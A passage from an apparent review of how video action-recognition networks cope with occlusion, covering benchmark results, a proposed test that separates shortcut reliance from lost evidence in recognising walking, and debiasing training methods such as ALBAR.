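| R50 | 67.4 | 57.1 | 33.7 | 6.4 |
| R2P1D | 59.3 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 14.6 |
| I3D | 67.5 | 58.6 | 44.6 | 16.2 |
| X3D | 69.3 | 50.9 | 34.7 | 16.7 |
| VideoMAE | 89.1 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 67.3 |
| MViT | 84.3 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| MViTv2 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 77.3 |

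R50 classified 67.4 per cent of the videos correctly with a static occluder and 6.4 per cent with one that jumped at random. Missing information can hardly explain this difference, because a jumping occluder soon uncovers what it has hidden, so the frames together show more of the scene than they do with a static one. The jumps also create large, sudden changes between frames. A convolutional filter that spans several frames responds to these changes whether the actor or the occluder causes them, which may be why networks with such filters lost the most accuracy. MViTv2 lost only 11 points, from 88.3 to 77.3 per cent.

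Random jumps should disrupt a periodicity detector less than circular motion does, because the jumps are irregular and circular motion is periodic. Instead, the jumps disrupted all four convolutional networks more. This suggests that the networks do not work like Polana and Nelson's detectors, but the evidence is weak because the jumps also produce larger changes from frame to frame, and many of the 101 actions scored have no steady rhythm.

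The type of object matters less than its movement. The three transformers did worst when the occluder was a cut-out person. MViTv2, for example, scored 75.2 per cent with a person, 82.1 with a cat, 83.7 with a motorcycle and 85.8 with a desktop computer. Grover and colleagues point to the more complex shape of a human figure. A pasted person might also bias the network towards a different action, as the motionless tennis player did in the test by Li and colleagues. The convolutional networks show no common pattern. R50 did worst with the motorcycle, and R2P1D did best with the person.

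### Occlusion that was there when the camera rolled

Pasted objects look artificial, so Grover and colleagues also collected real videos. They searched YouTube for 19 of the UCF101 actions, such as mopping and skateboarding, and kept 30 five-second clips of each in which something hid the action for at least two seconds. This dataset, UCF-19-Y-OCC, has 570 clips. (A later paper on adding body poses to video models, *Grounding Foundational Vision Models with 3D Human Poses for Robust Action Recognition* (2025), gives its size as 1,732 clips, so scores from different papers may not refer to the same videos.)

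| Network | UCF101 (%) | Natural occlusion (%) | Published relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2P1D | 88.3 | 49.3 | 0.55 |
| R50 | 89.4 | 50.9 | 0.57 |
| I3D | 89.1 | 52.9 | 0.59 |
| X3D | 91.2 | 56.3 | 0.62 |
| MViT | 93.5 | 64.3 | 0.69 |
| VideoMAE | 96.0 | 65.4 | 0.68 |
| MViTv2 | 96.5 | 66.3 | 0.69 |

The robustness scores in this table combine the effect of occlusion with the effect of changing the test videos. Their baseline is accuracy on the original UCF101 test videos, but the occluded clips come from a new search, show different people and places, and cover only 19 of the 101 actions. Networks often lose accuracy on a new source even without occlusion. If MViTv2 scored 76.5 per cent on unoccluded clips from the same YouTube search, its relative robustness to occlusion would be 66.3/76.5, or 0.87, the same as on UCF-101-O. If it still scored 96.5 per cent, the published 0.69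 would be right. Separating the two effects would require unoccluded clips of the same 19 actions from the same source.

Relative robustness is higher on natural than on synthetic occlusion for R50 (0.57 against 0.44) but lower for MViTv2 (0.69 against 0.87). Grover and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers are more vulnerable to occluders that come and go. The change of source could also explain the pattern. It would lower every network's score, but the synthetic test is unusually hard on convolutional networks because a third of its motion types are random jumps, which real occluders rarely make. The ranking of the two types of network is better supported, since all seven networks classified the same clips and the transformers again scored higher, by at least 8 points.

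### Covering the person or covering the scenery

In a pedestrian-detection system, a program has to find the person as well as name the action. Modi, Vineet and Rawat (*On Occlusions in Video Action Detection*, 2024) tested three programs that do both: MOC, YOWO and VCAPS. They scored the programs with v-mAP, which counts a prediction as correct only if the label is right and the predicted boxes overlap sufficiently with the person's true position throughout the action. This measure is stricter than accuracy, so the two are not comparable.

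Modi and colleagues separately varied how much of the actor and the background was hidden. They drew the smallest box that contains the actor's whole path through the video and treated everything outside it as background. They covered up to 20, 20 to 40 or 40 to 60 per cent of each region with objects. In another experiment, they left the actor untouched and blacked out the entire background. The table gives the results for 24 actions from UCF101.

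| Program | Ordinary videos | Up to 20% of actor's region | 20–40% | 40–60% | Actor visible, background black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 54.4 | 53.6 | 35.2 | 29.5 | 26.6 |
| YOWO | 48.8 | 38.5 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 32.2 |
| VCAPS | 75.5 | 51.5 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 53.1 |

Objects covering the background had little effect. With the lightest occlusion of the actor's region, VCAPS scored 51.4, 50.7 and 52.4 as background coverage rose from the lowest level to the highest. But MOC lost more than half its score when the background was removed completely, even though the actor was in full view. That loss was slightly larger than when objects covered about half of the actor's region.

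Modi and colleagues point out that a black background should make a person easier to find, and they conclude that the programs are highly biased towards background information. This agrees with the experiments on swapped scenery, though a figure on a black screen is also unlike anything in the training videos. When objects cover only half the scenery, the programs can still have background evidence, since a glimpse of a football pitch may be enough to indicate football. That evidence may disappear only when all the scenery is hidden.

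Moving the occluders lowered accuracy less consistently here than in the recognition tests. When they moved realistically instead of staying still, VCAPS fell from 32.3 to 21.7 on the UCF101 actions, but MOC improved from 26.8 to 31.9 on another dataset, JHMDB. Circular and wave-like paths produced small differences in both directions. None of these test videos contained the random jumps that had made R50 fail almost completely, so smooth movement may be a much smaller problem than the results with moving occluders in UCF-101-O suggest.

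Modi and colleagues also collected 1,743 real videos of the 24 actions, in which 64.1 per cent of the annotated people are partly hidden. VCAPS scored 9.9 on them, compared with 75.5 on the ordinary videos. The baseline problem is even worse here because the original videos mostly show one actor at low resolution, whereas the new ones have higher resolution and often show several people. This is partly because the researchers searched for events such as tandem surfing and tandem diving. A program that has learned to find one surfer may fail on two even if both are clearly visible.

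### An object that follows the actor

In *OccludeNet*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) say that the heavy occlusion in K-400-O, where an object can cover half the frame, leaves recognition "nearly impossible, even for humans". In the largest part of their own dataset, a program finds the actor in each frame of a Kinetics-400 clip and places a backpack, handbag, suitcase or dog over the middle of the person. The object measures 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the actor's bounding box. The researchers say that people can still recognise the actions, but they give no figures for this.

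| Network | Kinetics-400 (%) | 25% occluder (%) | 50% (%) | 75% (%) | K-400-O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3D | 70.47 | 67.60 | 63.34 | 55.43 | 34.3 |
| I3D | 71.28 | 68.48 | 64.26 | 57.26 | 33.6 |
| MViTv2 | 79.01 | 77.35 | 74.64 | 69.83 | 56.7 |
| VideoMAE | 79.34 | 77.67 | 75.72 | 71.14 | 58.1 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 82.15 | 80.81 | 78.85 | 74.66 | not tested |
| InternVideo2 | 84.34 | 83.33 | 81.61 | 78.04 | not tested |

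The losses are far smaller than on K-400-O. InternVideo2, the newest network in the table, lost 6.3 points with the largest occluder, a relative robustness of 0.93. I3D lost 14 points, compared with 41 in the test by Grover and colleagues.

Several features of the dataset keep these losses small. The background stays in view, and Shvetsova and colleagues found that objects and scenery alone often identify a Kinetics-400 action. A dog or backpack does not fill its own rectangle, so a 75 per cent occluder hides less than 75 per cent of the person, and in some clips it is present only part of the time. The source of the clips may also matter. The dataset draws on about 78,000 clips, a third of Kinetics-400 and roughly four times the size of its validation set, so many must be training clips. If some of these ended up in the test, the networks had already learned from the unoccluded versions.

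The loss of accuracy also varied widely between actions. Accuracy fell most for eating a burger or watermelon, brushing teeth, curling hair, clipping nails, clapping, sign language, and playing the flute or saxophone. It fell least for swimming, surfing and rock climbing. Zhou, Liu and colleagues explain that water or a rock face still indicates the action when the body is hidden, while a bathroom or a sofa gives little indication of what someone is doing with their hands. An object covering the middle of the body would also hide hands and small objects more often than it would hide an outstretched limb.

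OccludeNet includes smaller sets of videos with real occlusion. One would suit the study of walking particularly well because its seven classes include walking, indoor running and cycling, all filmed with various occluders. But the published results give only overall scores across the classes. In the main comparison, eight networks scored between 2.78 and 24.07 per cent, while random guessing would give about 14. In a separate comparison of training methods, X3D scored up to 54.63 per cent. Without unoccluded recordings of the same actions, or results by class, we cannot tell from these scores how hiding a walker's legs affects accuracy.

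### Deleting an arm or the legs

Researchers can hide a chosen body part exactly from a skeleton-based model by deleting that part's joints. Most current skeleton-based models are graph convolutional networks, which treat joints as points connected by bones and update each joint's description using its neighbours and the same joint in nearby frames.

*Parts-Mamba* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compiled results for many such models on NTU RGB+D. In one test, the joints of a body part are missing throughout the recording. In another, every joint is set to zero for a continuous run of frames, starting at a random point. Results for the second test are averages over five repetitions.

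| Model | Complete (%) | No left arm (%) | No right arm (%) | No hands (%) | No legs (%) | No trunk (%) | Half the frames blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 80.7 | 71.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 50.2 | 24.0 |
| 2s-AGCN | 88.5 | 72.4 | 55.8 | 82.1 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 28.0 |
| MS-G3D | 87.3 | 31.3 | 23.8 | 17.1 | 78.3 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| TCA-GCN | 90.2 | 75.4 | 53.4 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 25.6 |
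| CTR-GCN | 87.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 21.0 | 36.3 | 11.5 |
| STIGCN | 88.8 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 45.5 | 20.9 | 8.0 |

ST-GCN lost 3.3 points of accuracy without the legs and 20.2 without the right arm. Every model in the table lost more accuracy without the right arm than without the left, presumably because most of the participants were right-handed. The legs mattered less than either arm for five of the six models. The exception was TCA-GCN, which scored 75.2 per cent without the legs and 75.4 without the left arm. For 2s-AGCN, the legs mattered more than the hands.

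The loss without legs is small because NTU RGB+D consists largely of things that people do with their hands, such as drinking, brushing teeth and throwing. It has no class for a person walking alone. ST-GCN's average loss of 3.3 points could also be concentrated in a few actions. If the classes are equally large, it would lose about that much if it stopped recognising two of the 60 actions and was unaffected on the rest. Shen and colleagues give no results by action, so their figures do not show how much the legs matter for actions such as kicking.

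With the leg joints removed, CTR-GCN's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 21.0 per cent, while ST-GCN still scored 77.4 per cent. The remaining joints evidently held enough information to recognise most of the actions, so missing evidence alone cannot explain CTR-GCN's drop. Unless the tests treated the two models differently, the missing values themselves must have disrupted CTR-GCN, perhaps by spreading from the deleted joints to the rest of the skeleton.

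Accuracy also falls when frames are blank. With a tenth of the frames blank, ST-GCN fell to 69.3 per cent and CTR-GCN to 72.4. With a fifth blank, ST-GCN led by 57.0 to 54.1, and with half blank it scored 24.0 per cent against CTR-GCN's 11.5. Accuracy on complete recordings therefore does not predict robustness. ST-GCN has the lowest score in the table when nothing is missing, but it beats two newer models when half the frames are blank. The effect of a gap this long depends on the action. At one stride a second, two seconds of walking would still include a whole stride, but the gap could hide an entire throw.

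### The same number of joints, but different ones

Obstructions and narrow camera views often hide several neighbouring body parts at once. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Skeleton Visibility for Action Recognition*, simulated this by keeping only the joints inside a window. They centred the window on the head, the spine or the base of the spine, and sized it to keep about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the joints. Hyper-GCN, a 2025 model, scored 93.7 per cent on NTU RGB+D with the full skeleton and much less with only the joints inside the window.

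| Centre of the window | 75% of joints visible (%) | 50% (%) | 25% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 85.4 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Spine | 82.1 | 58.5 | 24.1 |
| Base of the spine | 65.1 | 34.1 | 7.3 |

With half the joints visible, moving the window from the head to the base of the spine lowered Hyper-GCN's accuracy by almost 32 points. A window around the head tends to leave out the legs first, while one around the base of the spine leaves out the head and any raised hand, so the result fits the small effect of deleting the legs. The other three existing models that Dai and colleagues tested show the same pattern. With a quarter of the joints visible, they scored 23.5 to 29.4 per cent when the window was around the head and 7.2 to 10.8 per cent when it was around the base of the spine.

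Of these conditions, the head-centred window with half the joints most resembles a pedestrian behind a parked car. Hyper-GCN's relative robustness there is 65.9/93.7, or 0.70. It would probably be lower for actions that people perform with their legs.

### Large video models

Newer models learn from far more video, but not all of them are robust. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* tested four such models on Something-Something V2 by training a small classifier on each model's features. In the most severe condition, with patches removed across both the picture and time, V-JEPA 2.1 classified 46.1 per cent of the clips correctly and VideoPrism 2.7 per cent. As with the still clips, VideoPrism's features hardly changed, and the similarity between intact and damaged clips was above 0.98. V-JEPA 2.1 learns by predicting the features of missing parts of a video, which may have made it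 more robust to this kind of damage. Scattered missing patches are easier to fill in from their surroundings than a leg hidden behind a wall.

Video language models have trouble combining partial views. T V, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, replaced each frame with four mostly black ones. Each showed 24 of 128 vertical strips, about 19 per cent of the picture. The visible strips changed so that the whole scene appeared within a short time, much as it would to someone walking past a fence and looking through the gaps.

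People lost almost no accuracy on these videos. The models' accuracy stayed between 0 and 12 per cent when the researchers varied the number and direction of the strips. T V and colleagues conclude that the models never assemble the scene from its parts, and that no correction at a later stage of processing could recover the scene. As with R50 and the jumping occluder, the evidence was in the video but spread over several frames.

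Some of the difficulty with occlusion arises even in still images. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 multimodal language models on questions about 1,365 images in which one object partly hides another. The models did significantly worse than people, and neither larger models nor extra reasoning before answering closed the gap.

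## How can a test tell reliance on a shortcut from loss of real evidence?

When a wall hides a walker's legs and a network no longer classifies the clip as walking, there are three possible causes. The wall may have hidden a shortcut on which the network relied too heavily, such as the rhythm of the legs. It may have hidden evidence that any observer would need. Or the wall itself may have disrupted the network's prediction, in which case the network would have made the same mistake even if the wall had hidden nothing relevant. Several of these causes can affect the same clip, and accuracy on occluded videos does not distinguish them.

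### Three causes of one drop

An occluder can disturb a network as well as hide evidence from it. Ordinary training videos don't have a grey bar across them, and adding one creates new edges, changes the brightness and, if the bar moves, adds movement. The jumping objects in the tests by Grover and colleagues may have harmed performance mainly in this way. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) hide parts of a picture by blurring them instead of blacking them out. A blurred clip stays closer to the training videos, so a fall in confidence is more likely to come from the missing detail than from the clip looking unusual.

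Researchers can estimate how much real evidence an occluder hides by testing people. *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021) started from UCF101 clips of people using objects and reduced them step by step, making the picture smaller or coarser or removing a frame. People recognised some tiny two-frame clips almost as well as the originals, which averaged 175 frames, but one further small reduction caused a clear drop in recognition. Experiments can therefore find the point at which the necessary evidence runs out, at least for people. Two frames cannot contain a repeated movement, so people did not need rhythm to recognise these actions.

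When occlusion lowers a network's accuracy, a hidden shortcut is the hardest cause to establish. It is reasonable to suspect one if the network loses much more accuracy than people do and the occluder does no harm elsewhere in the picture. But the network may instead be bad at using the evidence still visible, such as the swing of the arms. To distinguish these explanations, a test also needs clips that contain the suspected shortcut but not the action.

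### When accuracy should fall but does not

A network that still classifies a clip as "walking" when the legs are hidden may be using the arms and trunk, or it may have been relying on the pavement. A small drop in accuracy under occlusion can therefore be a sign of reliance on a shortcut, especially when people find the same occluded clip much harder to recognize.

In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) compared people with Side4Video, a video network, on 36 kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. They cropped each video into smaller and smaller pieces until fewer than half of the viewers could name the action. From the smallest recognisable pieces to the next size down, people's recognition fell by 31 to 43 points, depending on the action. Side4Video's confidence changed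 much less, ranging from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 19. For washing, people's recognition fell by 31.56 points, while the network's confidence fell by 3.12.

These figures exaggerate the contrast. The researchers chose the smaller pieces because people failed on them, which guaranteed a large human drop, but they did not choose any pieces based on the network's failures. They also compared two different quantities, the share of people who answered correctly and the network's confidence. For some actions, the network's confidence may have been too low to fall much further. For serving, it changed by an average of 0.00 points with a standard deviation of 0.01, which suggests that it was close to zero from the start. The absence of a drop is suspicious only if the network reliably recognised the action before anything was hidden.

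### A proposed test for walking

The test described here is a proposal. Several of its parts have precedents, but no published study appears to have combined them for walking.

Researchers could film several people on one path with a fixed camera while they walk, run, cycle, march in place and stand still. All five actions have the same scenery, so the network can't identify the action from the path. The network must already be trained on all five labels, because one without a label for marching may classify it as "walking", the nearest label it has. Its input must also span at least two strides, or researchers can't conclude anything about rhythm from the result.

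Each clip would appear in four versions, one untouched and three with a stationary opaque band of the same size and colour. In the first of these three, the band covers the strip where the legs move, as a low wall would. In the second, it covers the trunk. In the third, it covers plain wall or sky, where it hides nothing related to the action. The band over the background measures the disturbance caused by adding a band. The band over the trunk shows the effect of covering part of a person, although it may also hide some of the arm swing.

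The band should be a plain rectangle, because a mask cut to the outline of the legs would widen and narrow with each step and reveal the rhythm it is supposed to hide.

People would judge the same clips, but each viewer would see only one version of each clip, because someone who has already seen the legs would know the answer when they are no longer visible. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues took this precaution. They also mixed in easy clips to catch inattentive viewers, and replaced 17 people who did badly on them. Their viewers typed their own answers, which avoids suggesting a label. For a direct comparison, though, people and the network should choose from the same five labels, so that guessing would score 20 per cent for both.

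Finally, the test crosses the rhythm of the legs with the action:

| | Legs visible | Legs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks | rhythm and walking | walking without visible rhythm |
| Person cycles or marches in place | rhythm without walking | neither |

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar design with still images, pairing objects with textures. Its test images keep the usual pairing, break it, suppress the texture, or suppress the object. It measures both accuracy and how often the model's answer follows the texture.

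In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to robots that follow written instructions phrased like speech. In training, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint. In testing, they swapped the viewpoints and counted separately how often a robot did the instructed task and how often it attempted the task paired with that viewpoint in training. Two of the control programs never followed the viewpoint, but only one of them had some success at each of the three sizes of viewpoint difference, so a failure does not necessarily show reliance on a shortcut. In the walking test, a cyclist labelled "walking" would count towards the shortcut rate, while a cyclist labelled "standing" would be an ordinary error.

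### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. They are the percentages of clips that people and four imaginary networks would label "walking", for 200 clips of walkers and 200 clips of people cycling or marching in place.

| Clips | People | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers, no band | 98 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Walkers, band over background | 98 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 91 |
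| Walkers, band over trunk | 95 | 87 | 57 | 88 | 91 |
| Walkers, band over legs | 70 | 66 | 35 | 33 | 90 |
| Cyclists and marchers, no band | 3 | 6 | 8 | 71 | 84 |
| Cyclists and marchers, band over legs | 24 | 25 | 18 | 9 | 85 |

A simple way to remove the effect of disturbance is to subtract:

loss from hidden legs = accuracy with band over background − accuracy with band over legs

People lose 98 − 70, or 28 points, and Network A loses 24. With 200 clips, a score near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so the four-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Network A seems to lose about as much as a person does, which supports loss of real evidence as the explanation for its drop.

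Network B loses 57 points and Network C loses 59 when a band hides the legs, so the two would look almost equally fragile in an ordinary occlusion test. But Network B loses 32 points even when the band covers only plain wall or sky. The remaining 25 points are its loss from hidden legs, which is again close to the loss for human viewers, so most of Network B's drop comes from the band itself.

Network C loses 57 points when the legs are hidden, twice as much as people do, but hardly reacts when the band covers the background. These results alone could mean that it is bad at interpreting arms and trunks. However, it also calls 71 per cent of the cyclists and marchers walkers when their legs are visible, and only 9 per cent when their legs are hidden. Visible leg movement leads it to answer "walking" even when that is wrong, which supports the explanation that it relies on a shortcut.

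Network D loses only two points when the legs are hidden and would rank first for robustness. However, it labels about 85 per cent of the cyclists and marchers "walking", whether or not their legs are visible. It may have learned that people on paths are walking, or it may favour that label everywhere. Filming the same actions in a gym would help to distinguish these explanations.

The subtraction assumes that a band disturbs a network equally wherever it lies, which may be false because a band across a moving body creates edges at which limbs appear and disappear. Using the band over the trunk as the baseline partly checks this assumption. In the example, the losses become 25 points for people, 21 for Network A, 22 for Network B and 55 for Network C, so the interpretation stays the same. If the two baselines led to very different results, the test could not separate disturbance from lost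 evidence.

The drop in human accuracy under occlusion is also only a benchmark. A network may detect a slight head bob that people miss, or it may lack the experience that lets people guess what is happening behind a wall. If a network's accuracy drops as much as people's does, loss of real evidence is the more likely explanation, but the match doesn't prove it.

### Legs that swing together

Network C's errors would show that it relies on something about moving legs, but not that it relies on their rhythm. Researchers can test this more precisely with computer-rendered figures, because they can change the timing of the limbs without changing the clothes, lighting or scenery.

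The first change would keep each leg swinging once a second but make both swing forwards together, which no one does when walking. Peng and colleagues altered the timing of their dots in a similar way, but here the network would have to name the action instead of judging the direction.

The second change makes the steps uneven while the legs still alternate, as in the test of rhythm suggested earlier. Together, the two changes distinguish a network that relies on regular repetition from one that relies on coordination between the legs. These percentages of "walking" answers are again invented:

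| Figure | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs alternate, even steps | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Legs swing together, even steps | 90 | 12 | 45 |
| Legs alternate, uneven steps | 35 | 91 | 48 |

Pattern 1 would be evidence that the network relies on rhythm, provided it also recognises evenly spaced steps at each of the speeds in the uneven clip. Pattern 2 would be evidence that it relies on coordination. Pattern 3 would be ambiguous, because the network might need both cues or might fail on any unfamiliar movement. Pattern 1 would not show whether the network follows one leg or several limbs, but it would count against a detector that measures the distance between the ankles, because such a detector would lose its signal when the legs swing together.

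The network should not be trained on the altered figures before the test, because training on them with the label "walking" would teach it the answer. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) raises this problem for videos made of moving noise or dots, which preserve the movement between frames but give no appearance cues in any single frame. In earlier experiments with such videos, both the people and the model had trained on them, so their success did not show that they could apply what they had learned from ordinary footage.

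### A map suggests a shortcut, an intervention tests it

An explanation map marks the parts of a video that influence a network's answer, which can help researchers choose which actions to build special clips for. Most such maps combine where and when these parts appear. Vasu and colleagues separate the two by using one mask for location and another for time.

The method takes eight frames from a clip. The "where" mask keeps some pixels sharp and blurs the rest. The "when" mask gives each frame a value between 0 and 1. The method keeps frames above 0.5 and replaces each of the others with a copy of a nearby kept frame, usually the nearest, which stops the movement without removing the picture. Over 500 steps, it adjusts both masks to keep the network's confidence in its original verb and noun high while keeping as few pixels and frames as possible. In one clip classified as pouring water,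 the "when" mask kept two frames in which a hand works the tap above a pot, and the "where" mask covered the tap, pot and hand.

The researchers checked the masks by removing frames in order of importance. On cooking videos from EGTEA Gaze+, TSM's average confidence as frames were removed was 0.25 when the new masks set the order, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for two older methods. The frames that the new masks ranked as important therefore had a much larger effect on the network's confidence.

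Vasu and colleagues then sorted 200 of the cooking clips by predicted verb and looked for verbs that seemed to need little movement. The clearest case was "wash", for which the mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight and the network was about 90 per cent confident. A sink or running water may have been enough for it to name the action.

This result is suggestive, but only five clips had the label "wash". The mask kept an average of 0.8 frames per clip, or four frames in total, so in at least one clip it kept none. Even then, the published formula chooses a replacement for each frame separately, and the replacements may differ, so a nearly empty mask does not guarantee that the network received a motionless clip. The mask can also collapse because of the method's settings. This happened on Something-Something V2 when the researchers gave too little weight to the rule that separates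 the two masks, and the masked clips then rarely preserved the network's answer.

Even a perfect mask would show only what is sufficient for the network's answer. The program searches for a small set of frames that keeps confidence high, but the network might still use the washing movement whenever it is available. Vasu and colleagues say that the mask does not establish a shortcut. They propose a freeze-frame test, which repeats the frame with the most important appearance cues and measures confidence again. Confidence should stay high for "wash" if the network relies on static cues, and fall for an action that it recognises by movement. They also suggest keeping the appearance and changing the path of the movement. They report no results for either test.

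If the network stayed confident when the video was frozen, researchers would need another test to find out which static cue was responsible. They could cover the sink in one version of the frozen picture and the hands in another. If only covering the sink changed the answer, the network would be relying on the sink and not on the position of the hands. Researchers should choose what to cover in advance and use new clips, because a map made by searching through many masks may reflect peculiarities of the clips it came from.

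Maps that highlight the body need the same scrutiny. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) trained networks to distinguish three-point shots from free throws in basketball. Even when the players' full appearance was visible, the networks attended to the body parts involved in the movement. When the task was to identify the player, static appearance was often the useful signal. These results are a good reason not to assume static shortcuts in every task. But a map that highlights a shooting arm does not show whether the network used the arm's movement or its pose. Freezing the video would separate the two by removing the movement.

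For walking, a map concentrated on the legs would likewise be consistent with the network using rhythm, posture or the direction of a single step. The eight-frame method's developers consider it unsuitable for interactions that last longer than eight frames, so a mask that keeps only one frame would not show that the network had ignored rhythm over a longer clip.

### The snow around the skier

A test for shortcuts can itself contain a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, until the experimenters discovered that the rats could smell the paint and so could solve the maze without colour vision.

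Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, found a comparable flaw in the UCF101 version of SCUBA, which uses rectangular boxes to separate the actors from the scenery. In a skiing clip, the box included snow around the skier, so a network could still recognise skiing from the original background.

To correct this, Fioresi and colleagues used a segmentation program to trace each actor's outline, starting from the same boxes, and checked every video by hand. The table compares Swin-T's scores on the old and new tests after different kinds of training. StillMix, a method by Li and colleagues, mixes still frames into training videos, and ALBAR discourages a network from naming actions in motionless clips.

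| Training | SCUBA, boxes (%) | SCUBA, outlines (%) | Contrasted accuracy, boxes (%) | Contrasted accuracy, outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.31 | 18.78 | 36.82 | 17.53 |
| StillMix | 58.22 | 24.68 | 54.90 | 24.40 |
| ALBAR | 48.03 | 26.25 | 47.88 | 26.23 |
| ALBAR and StillMix | 57.63 | 31.17 | 57.58 | 31.14 |

The ordinary network's SCUBA score fell by more than half. The correction also put ALBAR ahead of StillMix, which had led by 7 points in contrasted accuracy on the old test but trailed by almost 2 on the new one. Fioresi and colleagues both developed ALBAR and changed the test. The visible snow is a sound reason for the change, but a check by another group would make the new ranking more convincing.

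Part of the drop in scores may come from lost evidence rather than the missing background, because a tight outline can also cut away something that belongs to the action. In a fencing clip, for example, Fioresi and colleagues had to add the opponent to make the scene more complete.

One way to test for this leak would be to keep only the strip of scenery between the actor's outline and the edge of the old box, and fill in the actor with a plain colour. If a network could still identify skiing from the snow in that strip, that would confirm the leak. The filled-in area should be a simple shape, since a skier's silhouette is also a clue. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline, in which a model gets none of the intended evidence and should fail. They also mention the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning designed to avoid shortcuts. Language models began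 to do suspiciously well on it, and it turned out to contain some shortcuts after all.

The proposed walking test needs such baselines as well. If the researchers filmed all the walkers in the morning and all the cyclists in the afternoon, a model could identify the action from the shadows. Before using the clips, they could train a simple classifier on versions without the people. With five equally common actions, it should score about 20 per cent on new clips. A higher score would mean that something in the background still predicts the label.

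### Why walking needs its own results

An average over many actions can hide a complete failure on one of them, and this might be true of ST-GCN's small loss without the leg joints. On a test with the same number of clips for each of HMDB51's 51 actions, a network that went from recognising 90 per cent of the walking clips to none would lose only 1.8 points of average accuracy.

Fioresi and colleagues report results on Waterbirds, a set of images showing land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water. An ordinary network correctly classified 99.16 per cent of land birds on land and 92.68 per cent of waterbirds on water. Its accuracy was 76.45 per cent for land birds on water and 50.00 per cent for waterbirds on land, which is no better than guessing. If 95 per cent of the test images showed the usual combinations, and both the usual and unusual images were split evenly between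 land birds and waterbirds, average accuracy would still be 94.3 per cent.

A report on the walking test should give the number of walking clips and the accuracy for each position of the band, next to the human results. It should also state how often the network calls other actions "walking", because a network that always gives this answer would score 100 per cent on walkers. If hiding the legs changes the answer from "walking" to "standing", the network may be treating hidden movement as no movement. If the answer changes to "cycling", the network may be responding to smooth travel behind the band.

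Results for individual clips can show changes that even an average for walking hides. If, out of 200 clips, the band makes 30 correct answers wrong and 26 wrong answers correct, accuracy falls by only two points, although the network's answer changes on more than a quarter of the clips. Separate results for side and front views would also help, because a walker's leg swing is much easier to see from the side.

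## Which training methods reduce reliance on scenes and objects?

Networks rely on scenery because it helps them predict the labels in their training videos. Debiasing methods are meant to reduce this reliance, either by penalising the network for using static cues or by changing the training videos. With some of these methods, networks label almost no motionless clips correctly but lose little accuracy on ordinary videos. The methods have been less successful at improving recognition of moving people in new surroundings.

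### Training against a scene classifier

The method in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, from 2019, adds two penalties to ordinary training. The first involves a second, smaller network, which tries to name the type of place from the action network's features. The smaller network learns to recognise places, while the action network learns features that make it fail. Researchers call this adversarial training. The action network minimises

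loss = action error − 0.5 × scene error

so its loss falls when the scene classifier makes more mistakes. Kinetics has no labels for places, so the researchers used the predictions of an image network trained on photographs of places.

For the second penalty, a detector finds the people in each video, and the program paints over them with the average colour of the frame. If the network can still name the action, it must be using the surroundings, so training pushes it to spread its confidence evenly over the labels. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the network gives each label. Entropy is zero when one label gets all the probability and highest when all labels get the same.

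With both penalties, the scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7 to 2.9 per cent, where chance is 0.3. The researchers then trained the action network further on other datasets. It scored 56.7 per cent on HMDB51, compared with 53.6 without the penalties. On Diving48, which contains 48 kinds of dive in similar surroundings, it scored 20.5 per cent, compared with 18.0. The gain was only one percentage point on UCF101, where the scenery is a better predictor of the action.

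Later tests were less favourable. When Li and colleagues trained TSM with this method, its score on SCUBA, the test with new backgrounds, fell from 37.39 to 36.95 per cent on Kinetics-400 and from 25.60 to 19.91 per cent on UCF101. When they trained only a simple classifier for HMDB51 on features from a Kinetics-trained TSM, the method lowered accuracy from 66.67 to 63.79 per cent, so reducing the scene information in features does not necessarily make them more useful for recognising actions.

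### Penalising correct answers on a motionless clip

ALBAR, the method that Fioresi and colleagues developed, needs neither labels for places nor a detector for people. It repeats one frame of each training clip to make a motionless copy and passes both versions through the same network. The network learns the label of the moving clip as usual. Three further losses apply to the motionless one:

- an adversarial loss, log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so the loss falls as p falls;
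- an entropy loss, which rewards an even spread of probability over all labels;
- a gradient penalty, which limits how strongly small changes in the still frame affect the output and makes training more stable.

The table shows how these losses affected Swin-T on HMDB51. SCUFO is the test with motionless clips, and the cue-conflict test places a motionless figure beside the moving one.

| Losses on the motionless clip | Ordinary videos (%) | SCUBA (%) | SCUFO (%) | Contrasted accuracy (%) | Cue-conflict test (%) |
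|---|---|---|---|---|---|
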